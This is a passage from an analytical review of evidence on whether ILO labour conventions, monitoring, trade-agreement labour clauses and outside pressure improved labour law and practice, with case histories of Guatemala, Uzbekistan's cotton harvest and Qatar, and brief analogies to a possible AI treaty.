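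Selection could also produce the negative result, if countries with worse conditions were more likely to ratify. Peksen and Blanton tested for this and found no statistically significant link. They also used the domestic legal hurdles to ratification to predict which countries would join, since a country's ratification procedure should have little to do with how it treats workers. These checks make selection a less likely explanation.

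It is harder to rule out that countries ratified just as their conditions were getting worse. Samwer notes that countries signed Conventions quickly after the break-up of the Soviet Union but could not adjust as quickly. Many of their economies were collapsing then, much as in the third invented case. Samwer controls for income and growth, but these figures capture only part of what happened to workers when state industries closed. Samwer also proposes using development aid to predict ratification, but this would not help much because aid can affect working conditions directly.

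Stricter scoring could also create a false decline. The 0-to-2 score relies on the US State Department's annual human rights reports. If those reports grew stricter over time, scores would fall as ratifications rose, even if working conditions stayed the same. Samwer's method removes the effect of any tightening that applied equally to all countries, and the paper adds two further corrections for changing standards. Stricter reports are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, unless officials became stricter mainly towards countries that were ratifying.

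Samwer's second measure, which counts violations of union rights, has a more serious flaw. One of its three sources is the Committee of Experts, which has much more occasion to record problems in a country that has ratified Convention No. 87. Ratification can therefore worsen a country's score just by bringing closer scrutiny.

The 0-to-2 score is also a poor match for the treaties. It covers wages, working hours and safety, which the seven Conventions did not deal with, and leaves out discrimination, the subject of two of them. A country could ratify both discrimination Conventions and end unequal pay without raising its score.

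The evidence does not support the one hopeful finding in Samwer's abstract, that Conventions can help in transition countries (those that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies). The estimate for workers' rights in these countries is positive but not statistically significant, and the estimate for union rights in practice is negative.

Ratification is negatively associated with working conditions in the data, but this is weak evidence that ratification harmed anyone. A crisis at the time of ratification, or closer scrutiny after it, would produce similar numbers.

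### Effects on countries that never ratified

All these studies treat countries that stay out of a Convention as if the Convention had no effect on them. In *Do international treaties have an impact only on ratifying States?*, Son (2023) questions this assumption. Using a database of maternity-leave rules in 160 countries from 1883 to 2018, Son found that countries expanded paid leave shortly after the International Labour Conference adopted its maternity protection Conventions, whether or not they ratified them. Son argues that governments did so to appear legitimate to others.

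If a treaty raises standards by 10 points in the countries that ratify and by 8 in the others, even a careful comparison of the two groups will find an effect of only 2. The studies that found no effect may therefore have underestimated what the ILO achieved. Britain may be an example, since according to Strang and Chang, its failure to ratify the equal pay Convention mobilised campaigners, who then won a new policy.

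A drawback of Son's approach is that when a treaty influences every country, there is no unaffected group to show what would have happened without it. Maternity leave might have spread anyway as more women took paid jobs. The main evidence for the ILO's influence is that the changes came so soon after the Conventions. That evidence also covers only legal entitlements to leave, not how many mothers received it.

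Better methods have changed the answer for at least one related treaty outside the ILO, the UN convention on discrimination against women. Earlier research had found that it improved women's political and social rights but not their economic rights. Gahagan's *Breaking Barriers* matched countries that ratified with similar countries and compared how each group changed afterwards. It found that ratification reduced the legal barriers to women's employment and helped move work from the informal economy, where employers avoid tax and registration, into the formal one. This suggests some caution about the older null results, although the convention has different supervisors and supporters from ILO treaties, so the finding may not apply to them.

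The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. *Globalization and Labor Standards Around the World* used survey data to measure union rights separately from the enforcement of labour law. Countries that had ratified more Conventions tended to have stronger union rights but no stronger enforcement. This is only a correlation, but it fits the common complaint that labour treaties improve the law without changing conditions in the workplace.

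### Labour clauses in trade agreements

The most detailed recent test of that complaint concerns trade agreements. Governments signed 351 of them between 1995 and 2021, and 102 contain labour provisions. These provisions are a milder version of the social clause that unions wanted in the 1990s, since each covers only the countries that sign the agreement. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso (2026), in *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?*, studied the provisions' effect in 105 developing countries over the same period.

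They called an agreement binding if it had a procedure for settling labour disputes. Some of these procedures can end in fines or the loss of trade benefits. They also measured how much each agreement covered, because labour provisions vary widely. In the 2007 agreement between Japan and Chile, the cooperation provision is a promise by both governments to raise public awareness of labour law. The EU's 2003 agreement with Chile sets up committees, provides for consultation with civil society and requires regular meetings to assess progress.

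Each country had one score for workers' rights in law and another for rights in practice, both based on ILO standards. The average was 8.9 for law and 4.6 for practice. The practice score was higher than the law score in only 28 of 3,081 cases, where each case is one country in one year.

To deal with selection, Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a country more likely to sign a labour clause but has no other connection with how it treats workers. Their instrument was how often a country's trade partners included labour clauses in their agreements. A country whose partners usually insist on such clauses is more likely to sign one, whatever its own labour conditions. The method then uses only the variation in labour clauses that this pressure explains.

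A one-standard-deviation increase in the depth of binding provisions raised the score for law by 0.59 points. Agreements without a dispute procedure had no detectable effect on either score. Without the instrument, the estimated effect of binding provisions on law was less than a seventh as large and not statistically significant. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso think this is because rich countries demand the strictest clauses from partners with the weakest labour rights. Their explanation matches the second invented case, in which countries with poor conditions join an effective treaty and make it look useless or harmful.

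They conclude that binding provisions do not affect rights in practice, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. The same increase in depth was associated with a gain of 0.13 points in practice, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.4 to a gain of about 0.6. The results are therefore consistent with both no change in practice and an improvement as large as the one in law. They also find that binding clauses widen the gap between law and practice, but this result is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

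The instrument may not be perfect either. Countries whose partners favour labour clauses may also have more foreign customers and campaigners who care about workers, and these could influence the law in other ways. Still, the result for law holds up under several checks, including a different set of labour rights scores.

The study also controls for how many core ILO Conventions each country had ratified, so its results bear on the claim that ratification does harm. In developing countries, extra ratifications had no significant link with rights in law or in practice. When the researchers added rich countries, each ratification was associated with a score for rights in law about 0.1 points higher, but there was still no link with rights in practice. The researchers did not correct these figures for selection, so the figures cannot show what ratification caused, but they do not support the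 claim that it makes workers worse off.

Other studies disagree about whether trade agreements improve labour practice. According to Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, Bazillier and Rana found in 2025 that legally enforceable provisions increased ratifications of ILO Conventions without reducing violations in practice, while agreements that set up institutions for cooperation improved both law and practice. Kareem found in 2024 that violations in practice rose under both EU and US agreements. Dewan and Ronconi found that Latin American countries which signed agreements with the United States hired more labour inspectors and carried out more inspections, because their labour agencies received larger budgets. Inspections are a necessary step towards better workplaces, and a change in the law does not guarantee them, but more inspections do not by themselves mean that conditions have improved.

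### Why world totals cannot settle the question

People often judge the ILO by how many workers still suffer the abuses it opposes. UNICEF's *Child Work and Child Labour* (2023) estimates that 245.5 million children were in child labour in 2000. The number fell by 94 million by 2016, then rose by 8 million by 2020. The ILO and UNICEF have since estimated that about 138 million children were in child labour in 2024. The ILO and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, more than they had estimated for 2016.

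The United Nations also tracks how well countries comply with labour rights, particularly freedom of association and collective bargaining, and Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso cite its finding that compliance fell between 2015 and 2023. In their own data, workers' rights declined in both law and practice, most steeply outside the rich countries. Ratifications of the core Conventions rose sharply over the longer period since 1995.

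The choice of years can easily make ratification look effective or ineffective. One could credit the fall in child labour from 2000 to 2016 to the 1999 Convention on its worst forms, which most countries ratified in those years, or look only at 2016 to 2020 and call the same Convention a failure, although its legal reach changed very little between the two periods.

World totals show how many children work, but not how many would work without the Conventions, because income, schooling, population growth, war and recession also affect the totals. Child labour can fall because incomes rise, even if treaties have no effect. The total can also rise when the number of children grows quickly in poor regions, even though each child is less likely to work. Near-universal ratification makes the Conventions' effect harder to isolate, because every ILO member has now ratified the 1999 Convention and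 there are no non-ratifying members left to compare them with.

### What the studies support

The evidence that international labour standards change laws is stronger than the evidence that they change workplaces. Studies find legal effects in maternity leave over more than a century and in developing countries with binding trade clauses, although neither result is about ratification alone. The best evidence that ratification itself brings material gains is the growth of welfare spending in rich democracies, where governments had the money and administrative capacity to act on what they signed.

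The lack of an effect on practice is less certain than many of the studies suggest. Researchers have had to rely on coarse scores, often drawn from a single government's reports, that could easily miss modest improvements. But if ratifying a core Convention regularly transformed working conditions, some of these studies should have found it. Ratification probably does little by itself in countries that lack inspectors, independent unions or courts that people can use. Ma (2025), in *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, adds that most research has focused on ratification and governments' reports about themselves, and has neglected complaints from unions and others.

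Governments that want an AI treaty could avoid some of these problems if they planned the evaluation before anyone ratified. If the treaty required human review of automated dismissals, for example, they could measure how often reviewers overturn the software's decisions, both in countries that join and in countries that stay out. They would need to start several years before the treaty takes effect. The figures should come from the same source everywhere. If the treaty's inspectors supplied them, the countries that joined would have more recorded violations simply because inspectors visited them.

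## Studies of monitoring: whether reporting and public criticism improve compliance

Monitoring could be more effective than ratification, because ratification happens once, while the ILO keeps questioning a government about a Convention for as long as the country is bound by it. A government that ratified mainly for appearances may still amend a law if the same jurists ask about it every three years and its own unions can read the question. The available studies suggest that monitoring improves labour law, but their evidence that it improves workplaces is weaker.

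### Thirty years of questions to Guatemala

*Fundamental labour standards and the shift from international to transnational labour law* (Van Thiel, 2025) traces what followed Guatemala's ratification of the minimum-age Convention in 1990. The regular procedure begins with a report in which the government describes its law and practice and answers earlier comments. Reports are due every three years for the fundamental Conventions and every six for most others. The employers' and workers' organisations that receive copies can add comments, and if they send these straight to the ILO's Office, the Office passes them to the government for a reply. Guatemala first reported on the minimum age in 1994 and has continued to report since, though sometimes late.

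The Committee of Experts, made up of 20 jurists, meets in November and December to examine the reports. It can send the government a direct request, which is a technical question or a request for more information. The ILO posts these requests online but leaves them out of the committee's annual report. For more serious or long-standing failures, the experts write an observation, which appears in the annual report. Between 1994 and 2022 they sent Guatemala twelve direct requests and ten observations on the minimum-age Convention alone.

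Some of the experts' questions took years to settle. One government decision let children over 13 carry loads suited to their age, although the minimum working age was higher. The experts asked several times whether the decision was still in force, and didn't establish that it was until 2018.

They also noticed a problem with the inspection figures. In sectors with evidence of child labour, inspections fell from 6,686 in 2015 to 1,734 in 2017, and the cases inspectors found fell from 85 to 26. Inspectors found about 15 cases per 1,000 inspections in 2017, slightly more than the 13 in 2015, so the fall in cases alone could have wrongly suggested that child labour was declining. In 2022 the experts asked the government why its inspectors found so few cases when its own national survey showed many children under 14 at work.

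Employers and workers can put an observation on the list for the Conference Committee, which meets each June. The government then has to answer in public before other governments, employers and unions. The committee adopts conclusions, which may recommend a change in the law or a visit by ILO officials. Van Thiel reports no committee discussion of child labour in Guatemala, but in 2007 the committee did discuss the country's record on collective bargaining.

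Guatemalan law improved over these years. A reform of the labour code let inspectors impose penalties directly, and in 2022 the ILO's experts welcomed decisions that raised the minimum working age to 15. Yet in early 2020 the British television programme *Dispatches* visited seven Guatemalan coffee farms linked to Starbucks and five linked to Nespresso, and found children under 14 working on all of them, for around eight hours a day, six days a week. Child labour might have been worse without the ILO's questions. But the journalists found this by visiting the farms, whereas the experts work mainly from documents.

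### When someone complains

Regular reports follow a timetable, but the ILO also has procedures that start only when someone brings a case.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Which states it covers | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation (Article 24) | An employers' or workers' organisation | States that have ratified the Convention | A three-party committee examines the case and recommends remedies |
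| Complaint (Article 26) | Another state that has ratified the Convention, a Conference delegate or the Governing Body | States that have ratified the Convention | The Governing Body may appoint a commission of inquiry |
| Freedom of association complaint | Usually a union or employers' organisation | All members | The Committee on Freedom of Association examines the case and recommends remedies |
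| Article 33 | The Governing Body | States that ignore a commission of inquiry or the International Court of Justice | The Governing Body recommends action to the Conference |

A representation can bring faster results than the reporting cycle. Guatemala faced one over forced labour in 1996. Its first report afterwards left out the information the Governing Body had asked for, but a year later the country had followed most of the recommendations.

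A commission of inquiry is the ILO's most serious form of investigation. Its three independent members examine the complaint and recommend steps, with a deadline for taking them. The government has three months to accept the recommendations or propose taking the dispute to the International Court of Justice, whose decision is final. The Governing Body has appointed only about 15 commissions in more than a century, so a government can reasonably expect a complaint to end before that stage. A complaint brought against Guatemala in 2012, for example, ended in 2018 without a commission being appointed.

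Article 33, which the ILO has rarely used, is for governments that still refuse to comply. Menashe (2026) points out in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters* that the article's open wording leaves room for sanctions.

The freedom of association procedure has the widest reach, since it also covers states that have not ratified the relevant conventions. The Committee on Freedom of Association received 3,417 complaints between 1951 and 2021, half of them from Latin America. Van Thiel warns against reading these figures as a count of violations. Latin America has many unions able to bring a case, whereas a country that jails anyone who starts an independent union may produce few complaints.

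Indonesia had not ratified Convention No. 87 when an international union confederation filed a complaint against the country in 1994. Two years later the government imprisoned Dita Sari, a labour activist who had led a large strike. The committee called for her release, and the government did not reply. President Suharto fell in May 1998, and his successor ratified the Convention a month later. ILO officials visited Sari in prison that August, and the new president ordered her unconditional release in July 1999.

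The change of regime was probably the main reason for Sari's release, since the committee could not get an answer about her while Suharto was in power. But Sari was still in prison after the new government had, by its own account, released the other detained labour activists. The committee kept asking about her by name, which made her continued imprisonment harder to overlook.

### A quarter of the reports do not arrive

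The regular system depends on governments sending reports, and many do not. For their 2026 report, the experts received 1,340 reports from governments, or 73.7% of those they had requested, according to the ILO's *تقرير لجنة الخبراء بشأن تطبيق الاتفاقيات والتوصيات* (2026), the Arabic edition of the report's general section. That implies they had requested about 1,818 and nearly 480 were missing. Employers' and workers' organisations sent 856 comments. The experts issued 1,658 comments of their own and noted progress "with satisfaction" in 25 cases across 24 countries. In three cases they asked the government to give the June Conference full details.

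Dividing the 25 cases of progress by the 1,658 comments does not give a success rate, because many comments only ask for information, and a government that starts drafting a law this year may take several years to pass it. The count of cases could also overstate the comments' influence, since a government may have had its own reasons for a reform that the experts had requested.

Late and missing reports are an old problem that has become worse. Governments sent 95% of the reports due in 1957 and about 70% in 2009. In 2019 the share fell below 70% for only the second time in the ILO's history, after 1944. Van Thiel says this happens because some labour ministries cannot manage the paperwork, which grows with each new ratification, and because some governments would rather avoid scrutiny.

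Employers see the volume of comments as a sign that many states ratified without checking whether they could comply. In their 2025 exchange with the experts' chair, they proposed abolishing direct requests and leaving the Office to ask for clarifications. The workers' group defended the requests as a legitimate part of the dialogue with governments. The employers are probably right that some governments ratified too quickly, but that is a reason to help those governments comply, and the experts can hardly judge compliance without asking questions.

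In November 2025 the Governing Body agreed on a reform that mainly changes the paperwork. From 2027 governments will report by theme instead of sending a separate report on each Convention. The ILO's *The Future of Reporting* (2026), a presentation on the new system, lists 15 themes, such as child labour, forced labour and wages. Governments will complete only the sections of an online form that cover Conventions they have ratified, and will answer any comments still open. Most subjects will stay on three-year or six-year cycles, and labour inspection will move to four years. The ILO will phase the system in by 2034. In the presentation's example, an imaginary country would send between two and five reports a year.

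In 2026, the transitional year, governments owe no regular reports. They send only first reports on newly ratified Conventions and reports that an ILO body has specifically requested, so the next reporting rate will not be comparable with the 73.7% rate.

Simpler forms should help a ministry with too few staff but will not persuade a government that prefers not to answer. The reform also limits who sees the information. Other governments will be able to read a report once the experts have examined it, unless the reporting government has marked the information as restricted. The ILO wants to give the public access to information on national laws that comply. This would help a government looking for a model to copy, but a union trying to prove a violation needs information on laws that do not comply.

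### Whether critical reports change what governments do

A critical report can have an effect without a penalty if people outside the monitoring body use it. Ma, a political scientist at Harvard, sets out two conditions for this. An audience must care about the violation and be able to put pressure on the government, and the report must tell that audience something it did not know or could not easily find out. Ratification alone provides little of this information, but an observation may name the section of the labour code that breaks the treaty. A union can then cite the observation in court, and an opposition politician can raise it in parliament.

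Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg (2021) carried out the first systematic test of this idea in *Compliance without coercion*. They found that ILO reporting had significant and lasting effects on respect for labour rights. Governments responded fairly soon after a report, and repeated reports brought further improvement over time. The effects were stronger in democracies, in countries with more resources, and where more non-governmental organisations worked on labour issues. *Reporting Matters* (2020), an earlier version of the study, also found that reporting was especially effective against severe violations.

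These differences between countries support the idea that reports work through people within each country. A union in a democracy can use an observation openly, and a government with money can hire the inspectors the experts ask for. The effect did not vary with a country's dependence on the outside world, which is evidence against the view that governments respond mainly because they fear losing trade. The differences between countries also mean that monitoring helps workers least in poor dictatorships.

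The finding on severe violations needs more caution. Critics tend to write about a country when conditions are at their worst, and unusually bad conditions often improve the next year with or without criticism. Some of the improvement may therefore be ordinary recovery. Ma also notes that the study did not separate changes in law from changes in practice.

Koliev and colleagues found, surprisingly, that it made no difference whether the ILO shamed a government as well as reporting on it. Shaming may add little once the facts are published. Or the ILO may shame the most stubborn governments, in which case shaming could work and still appear ineffective.

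The result therefore depends on how the ILO chooses its targets. Koliev and Lebovic studied that choice from 1989 to 2011 in *Selecting for Shame* (2018). Ma cites their work to support the point that direct requests depend less on politics than published criticism does. Politics can clearly affect which cases the Conference Committee discusses, as the 2012 deadlock over its list of cases showed. Cases that employers or workers want to avoid can be left off the list for reasons unrelated to how badly a country treats its workers. The Committee of Experts is a partial safeguard because it publishes its observations whether or not the Conference Committee takes them up.

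Governments care about how they are judged in public. In June 2026 two of them insisted on a vote on the Conference Committee's conclusions about their own cases, one for the third time, according to the European Union's *ILC114* (2026), a statement for the committee's closing discussion. Another government did not make itself available when the committee expected it. A government would be unlikely to fight conclusions it thought were worthless. But these governments were defending their reputations, which may have been easier than changing their laws.

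### Information from unions and other outsiders

Ma expected the Committee on Freedom of Association, which acts on outside complaints, to change both law and practice, and the Committee of Experts, which in Ma's account relies on governments' own reports, to change only law. The reason is that a labour ministry can describe its laws accurately without mentioning that police broke up a strike, while unions can supply the names and dates.

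Ma tested this with data on 177 states from 1985 to 2012. The outcome was a score for union and bargaining rights based on 37 kinds of violation, 21 in law and 16 in practice. More serious violations lower the score more. For example, a country loses 10 points for a general ban on unions and one point for requiring workers to get official permission to join a union.

To measure the experts' influence, Ma treated monitoring as starting in the year a country had ratified both Conventions No. 87 and No. 98. Twenty-three countries reached that point during the period. Ma matched each with similar countries that had not, then compared how their scores changed. The score for law rose by 0.15 to 0.2 of a standard deviation and stayed higher for about three years, but the difference was no longer statistically clear after that. Ma detected no change in the score for practice.

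This tests ratification and monitoring together, because monitoring begins when a country ratifies. If a country rewrote its labour code in order to ratify, the result would be the same even if the experts never sent it a question. Ma also overstates how closed the experts' process is. Employers' and workers' organisations sent 856 comments for the ILO's 2026 report, so the experts do not have to rely on governments alone. The number may have been lower in the years Ma studied, but unions already had the right to comment.

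Ma counted the Committee on Freedom of Association's new reports on each country. In this period, the committee issued more than 3,000 reports on over 1,000 complaints. The regression compares each country's change in score with the number of reports the year before, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them. With control variables, each extra report was associated with a gain of 0.07 points in law and 0.11 points in practice. Without them, the gain in law is not significant, but the gain in practice hardly changes. The effect is small, since raising the practice score by one point would take about nine reports.

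Part of the effect could come from how the score is made, since the ILO's own reports are one of its three sources. Suppose a country normally scores 20 but drops to 18 in 2001, when the committee reports a violation. If nobody records that violation in 2002, the score returns to 20. In the regression, the report is then followed by a two-point improvement, even if the committee had no influence.

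Ma checked for this by removing every violation that only ILO reports had documented. The estimates shrank slightly, and the gain in practice was then significant only at the 10% level. The result is therefore less likely to be purely an artefact, but the remaining sources are not fully independent of the complaints, because one is an annual survey by the international trade union confederation, which also brings complaints to the ILO.

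Ma also tested the effect of direct requests, which the employers proposed abolishing. The experts sent 1,651 of them under the two Conventions between 1985 and 2012, and the requests had little additional effect on compliance. This gives the employers' proposal some support, although the experts often send direct requests to find out whether there is a violation to criticise.

China's dealings with the ILO show better than the regression does how outside information might work. China had ratified neither Convention when the international union confederation complained about the killing and arrest of workers in the 1989 crackdown. A senior labour ministry official publicly called some of the committee's requests "utterly unjustifiable", but privately kept asking ILO staff what to do about the case. By the time the committee closed the case in 1992, the government had supplied the names of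 more than 100 labour activists and the charges against them. Human rights groups and foreign governments obtained the list, and according to Ma it played an important part in the release of many of the activists.

China was under pressure from many directions after 1989, so the ILO cannot take all the credit for those releases. The list is easier to attribute to the ILO, because the committee had asked for it and the government had at first refused. Ma's claim that later complaints helped bring about China's 2007 labour contract law is weaker, since the government had its own reasons to calm unrest among migrant workers.

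An AI agreement that relied on companies' reports about their own systems would have the same gap. A developer can accurately describe its rules on human review without mentioning that reviewers have ten seconds for each decision. The reviewers know this, and their union may too. The ILO's experience suggests letting reviewers and unions submit evidence without going through the company, and requiring the company to reply.

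### Who acts on the findings

Much of the pressure on governments and companies comes from outside the ILO. Menashe argues that trade agreements, company codes of conduct and other outside schemes increasingly rely on the ILO's standards, interpretations and monitoring, even where the law does not require them to. Competing countries and companies want to know that their rivals are following the same rules, and the ILO offers a benchmark that most of them accept. The ILO supplies the findings, and others decide whether a country should lose its trade benefits, or a supplier its contract, over a violation.

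This partly answers Alston's worry that scattered enforcers would each apply labour principles in their own way. Menashe shares the concern, because governments and companies that enforce a standard have their own interests, but she thinks a common benchmark makes the results more consistent. Her argument is about which rules outsiders adopt, and does not show how often they act on a violation or whether workers are better off when they do.

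Outside enforcement also makes it harder to isolate the effect of monitoring. Cambodia ratified both union Conventions in 1999, the same year a textile agreement with the United States began linking its export quotas to labour conditions. Ma compared Cambodia with a weighted combination of countries that had ratified neither Convention. In the following years, Cambodia's score for law was 6.76 points higher on average, but its score for practice showed no clear difference. To test whether trade pressure alone could explain this, Ma looked at Canada and Mexico after NAFTA and found no similar improvement in law. But NAFTA's labour agreement mainly obliged each country to enforce its existing laws, which gave neither much reason to write new ones, whereas Cambodia could earn larger quotas by improving labour conditions. The comparison therefore does not rule out the American deal as the main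 cause of Cambodia's improvement.

### Publishing factory inspections

National scores are too coarse to show what happens in a particular workplace. Better Work, an ILO programme for the garment industry, has more direct evidence. Two assessors spend two days at each factory, checking documents and interviewing managers and workers. In five countries, the programme began to publish some of each factory's violations on a public website.

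In *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards*, Li, Kuruvilla and colleagues (2025) tested whether publication changed compliance, using 5,330 of these assessments from 1,841 factories between 2015 and February 2020. Disclosure started in Jordan and Vietnam in 2016, in Indonesia and Haiti in 2017, and in Nicaragua in 2018. Factories in Bangladesh and Cambodia, which were not on the website, served as the comparison group. Li and colleagues measured the share of standards each factory met and compared how much that share changed in the two groups.

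| Type of standard | Number of standards | Gain after disclosure, main method | Gain, alternative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 | 2.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Unpublished, on a similar subject | 57 | 3.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Unpublished, on other subjects | 72 | 2.6 points | 4.7 points |

The gains are in percentage points, so a gain of 2.5 on the 24 published standards means that a typical factory met a little over half a standard more than it otherwise would have. This is modest, but factories in the disclosure countries failed only about 9% of these standards on average, so they had little room to improve.

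Li and colleagues expected that factories might neglect the standards the website left out. They found that unpublished standards improved at least as much as published ones, and concluded that the benefits had spread. That may be right, since a better compliance officer hired to fix the fire exits will probably improve other things too. But the same pattern would appear if something other than the website, such as a new labour law or better factory management, had improved factories in those five countries. If disclosure were the cause, one might expect the published standards to improve most.

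Another weakness is that the study's 1,841 factories are in only seven countries, and disclosure began country by country. Anything else that affected every factory in Vietnam after 2016 could therefore look like an effect of the website. The two groups followed similar trends before disclosure, which makes the comparison more credible but does not rule out a later change.

Both comparison countries had some disclosure. Cambodia had its own website from 2014, and a separate safety programme in Bangladesh published inspection results for each factory. This would tend to hide some of the benefit of disclosure. When Li and colleagues counted Cambodia and Haiti as having had disclosure throughout, the estimated gains were larger. All the results come from Better Work's own assessors, so a factory that became better at preparing for their visits would appear to have improved.

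Activists have put much of their effort into making clothing brands more open about their suppliers, but factories that supplied more transparent brands did not improve more than others. The disclosure programme's website did not name the brands, so they may have had little to fear from it. Having a workplace union also made no statistically significant difference, but some unions in the study could not operate freely, so Li and colleagues do not conclude that unions are unimportant. Unions in Indonesia and Cambodia have asked for a larger role in the programme.

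Press attention had mixed effects. After disclosure began, factories that had already been in the news for violations improved more on the published standards, but less on unpublished standards about other subjects. They may have moved staff and money to the problems that outsiders could see. AI developers could respond in the same way if a regulator published the results of a fixed set of safety tests. A company under heavy scrutiny would have a strong incentive to improve on those tests first, so the regulator would need to keep checking safety issues that the published tests did not cover.

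## Country case histories: what happened when outside pressure was added

Statistics cannot easily separate the ILO's influence from pressure by trade partners, as Cambodia's reforms showed, but a country's history can show who acted first and what the government did next. In Uzbekistan and Qatar, ILO involvement and outside pressure came before substantial reform. Myanmar reformed and then reversed course, and Belarus has hardly changed.

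Four selected histories cannot show how often pressure works. If ten governments face boycotts and one reforms, that one will attract most of the attention, and even an accurate account of its reform may give readers far too much confidence in boycotts. Article 33, the ILO's last resort against governments that ignore a commission of inquiry, avoids this selection problem because all its uses are known. Bart (2026), in *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo*, counts three uses in more than a century, two against Myanmar and one against Belarus. But these governments had already ignored every milder measure, so their response is weak evidence of how a more cooperative government would react.

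### Uzbekistan's cotton harvest

For decades the Uzbek state set cotton quotas and sent students, teachers, doctors and other citizens into the fields each autumn to meet them. Human rights campaigns led to a boycott in 2006. According to the BEARR Trust's *The cotton curse*, 331 brands supported it, including Adidas, H&M and Walmart, and the United States blacklisted Uzbek cotton in 2010. From 2015 the ILO monitored the harvest each year under an agreement with the World Bank, which was financing agriculture, water and education projects in the country.

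The ILO's *Third-party monitoring of child labour and forced labour* (2020) reports that about 448,000 people, or 14% of pickers, were working under coercion early in the ILO's monitoring. The number fell to 170,000 (6.8%) in 2018 and 102,000 (5.9%) in 2019, when the ILO found only isolated cases of child labour.

The boycott of Uzbek cotton had lasted ten years before the number of adults forced to pick it fell sharply. President Islam Karimov died in 2016, and his successor, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, wanted foreign investment. Pickers' pay rose from 200 soums per kilogram in 2015 to between 800 and 1,400 in 2019, though inflation offset part of the rise. In 2019 the government doubled the number of labour inspectors to 400 and raised fines for forced labour tenfold. It punished 259 officials and managers that season, mostly with fines, and made forced labour a crime in January 2020.

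Forced labour fell partly because the harvest needed fewer pickers. If the share of forced pickers had stayed at 6.8% in 2019, the smaller workforce of 1.75 million would have included about 119,000 forced pickers. By this calculation, about three-quarters of that year's fall came from the smaller workforce and a quarter from a lower rate of coercion. Growing less cotton and using more machines is a good way to reduce forced labour, but it does not show that local officials had stopped threatening people.

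*Unfinished work in the fight against forced labor* (2020), a report by the independent monitor Uzbek Forum, includes messages from firefighters whom officials had sent to pick cotton in 2019. One group said they paid 22,000 soums a day for inedible food and that when they complained, the men in charge asked whether they wanted to lose their jobs. The food charge was nearly a quarter of the average picker's daily earnings in the ILO's survey. These messages are compatible with what the ILO found. The ILO reported that the ban on recruiting students, teachers, nurses and doctors held that year, but that heads of other institutions were still recruiting their employees.

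Critics had already disputed how the ILO distinguished willing pickers from forced ones. An American clothing industry association objected to a new category of "reluctant workers", according to Just Style's *ILO Uzbekistan reporting raises serious concerns*. Counting people as reluctant instead of forced lowers the headline figure for forced labour. The Corruption and Human Rights Initiative then published an evaluation alleging factual errors and serious flaws in the method. In Just Style's *ILO defends Uzbekistan cotton reporting methods*, the ILO calls its methods "rigorous" and says it keeps refining them.

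The dispute casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the direction of change. Uzbek Forum, which had strong reason to publicise abuses, also described "major progress" in 2019. The ILO's later surveys found further improvement. Just Style reported that the ILO interviewed 11,000 pickers for 2021 and found that about 1% had experienced direct or perceived coercion.

The ILO and the campaigners disagreed about when buyers should return. The ILO announced that systemic forced labour had ended with the 2020 harvest and, in a statement carried by Modern Diplomacy, *Systemic forced labour and child labour has come to an end* (2021), encouraged companies to buy Uzbek cotton responsibly. The Cotton Campaign, the coalition behind the boycott, ended it only in 2022, after Uzbek Forum found no systematic forced labour in the 2021 harvest. The government had to satisfy both the ILO and monitors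 it did not pay or invite. Global Voices' *Is this the end of forced labor for Uzbekistan's cotton industry?* (2024) credits both these local monitors and the government's willingness to respond.

The change has largely lasted. In *Will Uzbekistan Finally Solve the Problem of Forced Labor Through Mechanization?* (2026), Uzbek Forum reports isolated cases of forced labour in the 2025 harvest, including some where people had to pick cotton or pay for a replacement because volunteers were scarce. These cases persist because the state still controls production. Global Voices reports that the government abolished cotton quotas by 2020, but the Cotton Campaign's *New Report Shows State Coercion Of Farmers Creates Risk Of Forced Labor* describes officials still enforcing strict production quotas. Farmers also cannot afford to pay enough to attract pickers, so local officials with targets to meet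 still have a reason to force people into the fields.

Farmers have gained less than pickers. Researchers interviewed 75 farmers for a joint investigation, described in Human Rights Watch's *Uzbekistan* (2026). The full report, Human Rights Watch's *Abuse and Exploitation of Cotton and Wheat Farmers in Uzbekistan* (2026), accepts that the government ended state-imposed forced picking. But one farmer, who wanted to choose what to plant and where to sell it, told the researchers, "Farmers have no freedom." The boycott had targeted forced picking, and buyers had no similar campaign to support over the state's treatment of farmers.

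### Qatar before and after the World Cup

Qatar depends on migrant workers. Under its sponsorship system, known as *kafala*, they needed an employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country, so an employer who withheld wages could also stop a worker from going elsewhere. Worker delegates at the ILO's 2014 Conference filed a complaint that could have led to a commission of inquiry. Qatar was preparing to host the 2022 football World Cup, and unions, journalists and human rights groups were already reporting on conditions at its building sites.

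The Governing Body closed the complaint in November 2017, after Qatar agreed to a cooperation programme with the ILO. The programme began in 2018, with an ILO office in Doha. That year Qatar removed the exit-permit requirement for most workers, and in 2020 it passed laws that let them change jobs without their employer's consent and created a minimum wage for all workers. The programme also helped set up a system to detect unpaid wages and reorganised how workers' complaints were handled.

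The threat of an inquiry and the publicity before the tournament probably gave Qatar a reason to agree, and the ILO gave it a way to respond without admitting defeat. The evidence cannot show how much each contributed. But the government accepted an ILO office while a complaint was pending and changed the central rules of the system within three years, which suggests the combination mattered.

Accounts of the results differ. The Qatari labour ministry welcomed the ILO's November 2022 report, and Gulf Times' *ILO* presented it as confirmation that the government was carrying out its reforms. A year later the ILO found continued commitment but also "significant challenges", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO report on its cooperation with Govt of Qatar*. The advocacy group Migrant-Rights.Org says in *Qatar's performance reports on labour law reforms raises concern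 of regressing* (2023) that its own investigations agree with Amnesty International's findings, which are based on workers' testimony and are far less optimistic than the ILO's.

Some of this disagreement comes from the gap between law and practice. The workers' accounts are better evidence of practice, although people who contact a human rights group may have had worse experiences than most. The ILO was also reporting on a programme that it ran with the ministry and could not continue without the ministry's consent. Its reports may still be accurate, but this is a good reason to read them alongside accounts from groups that didn't need that consent.

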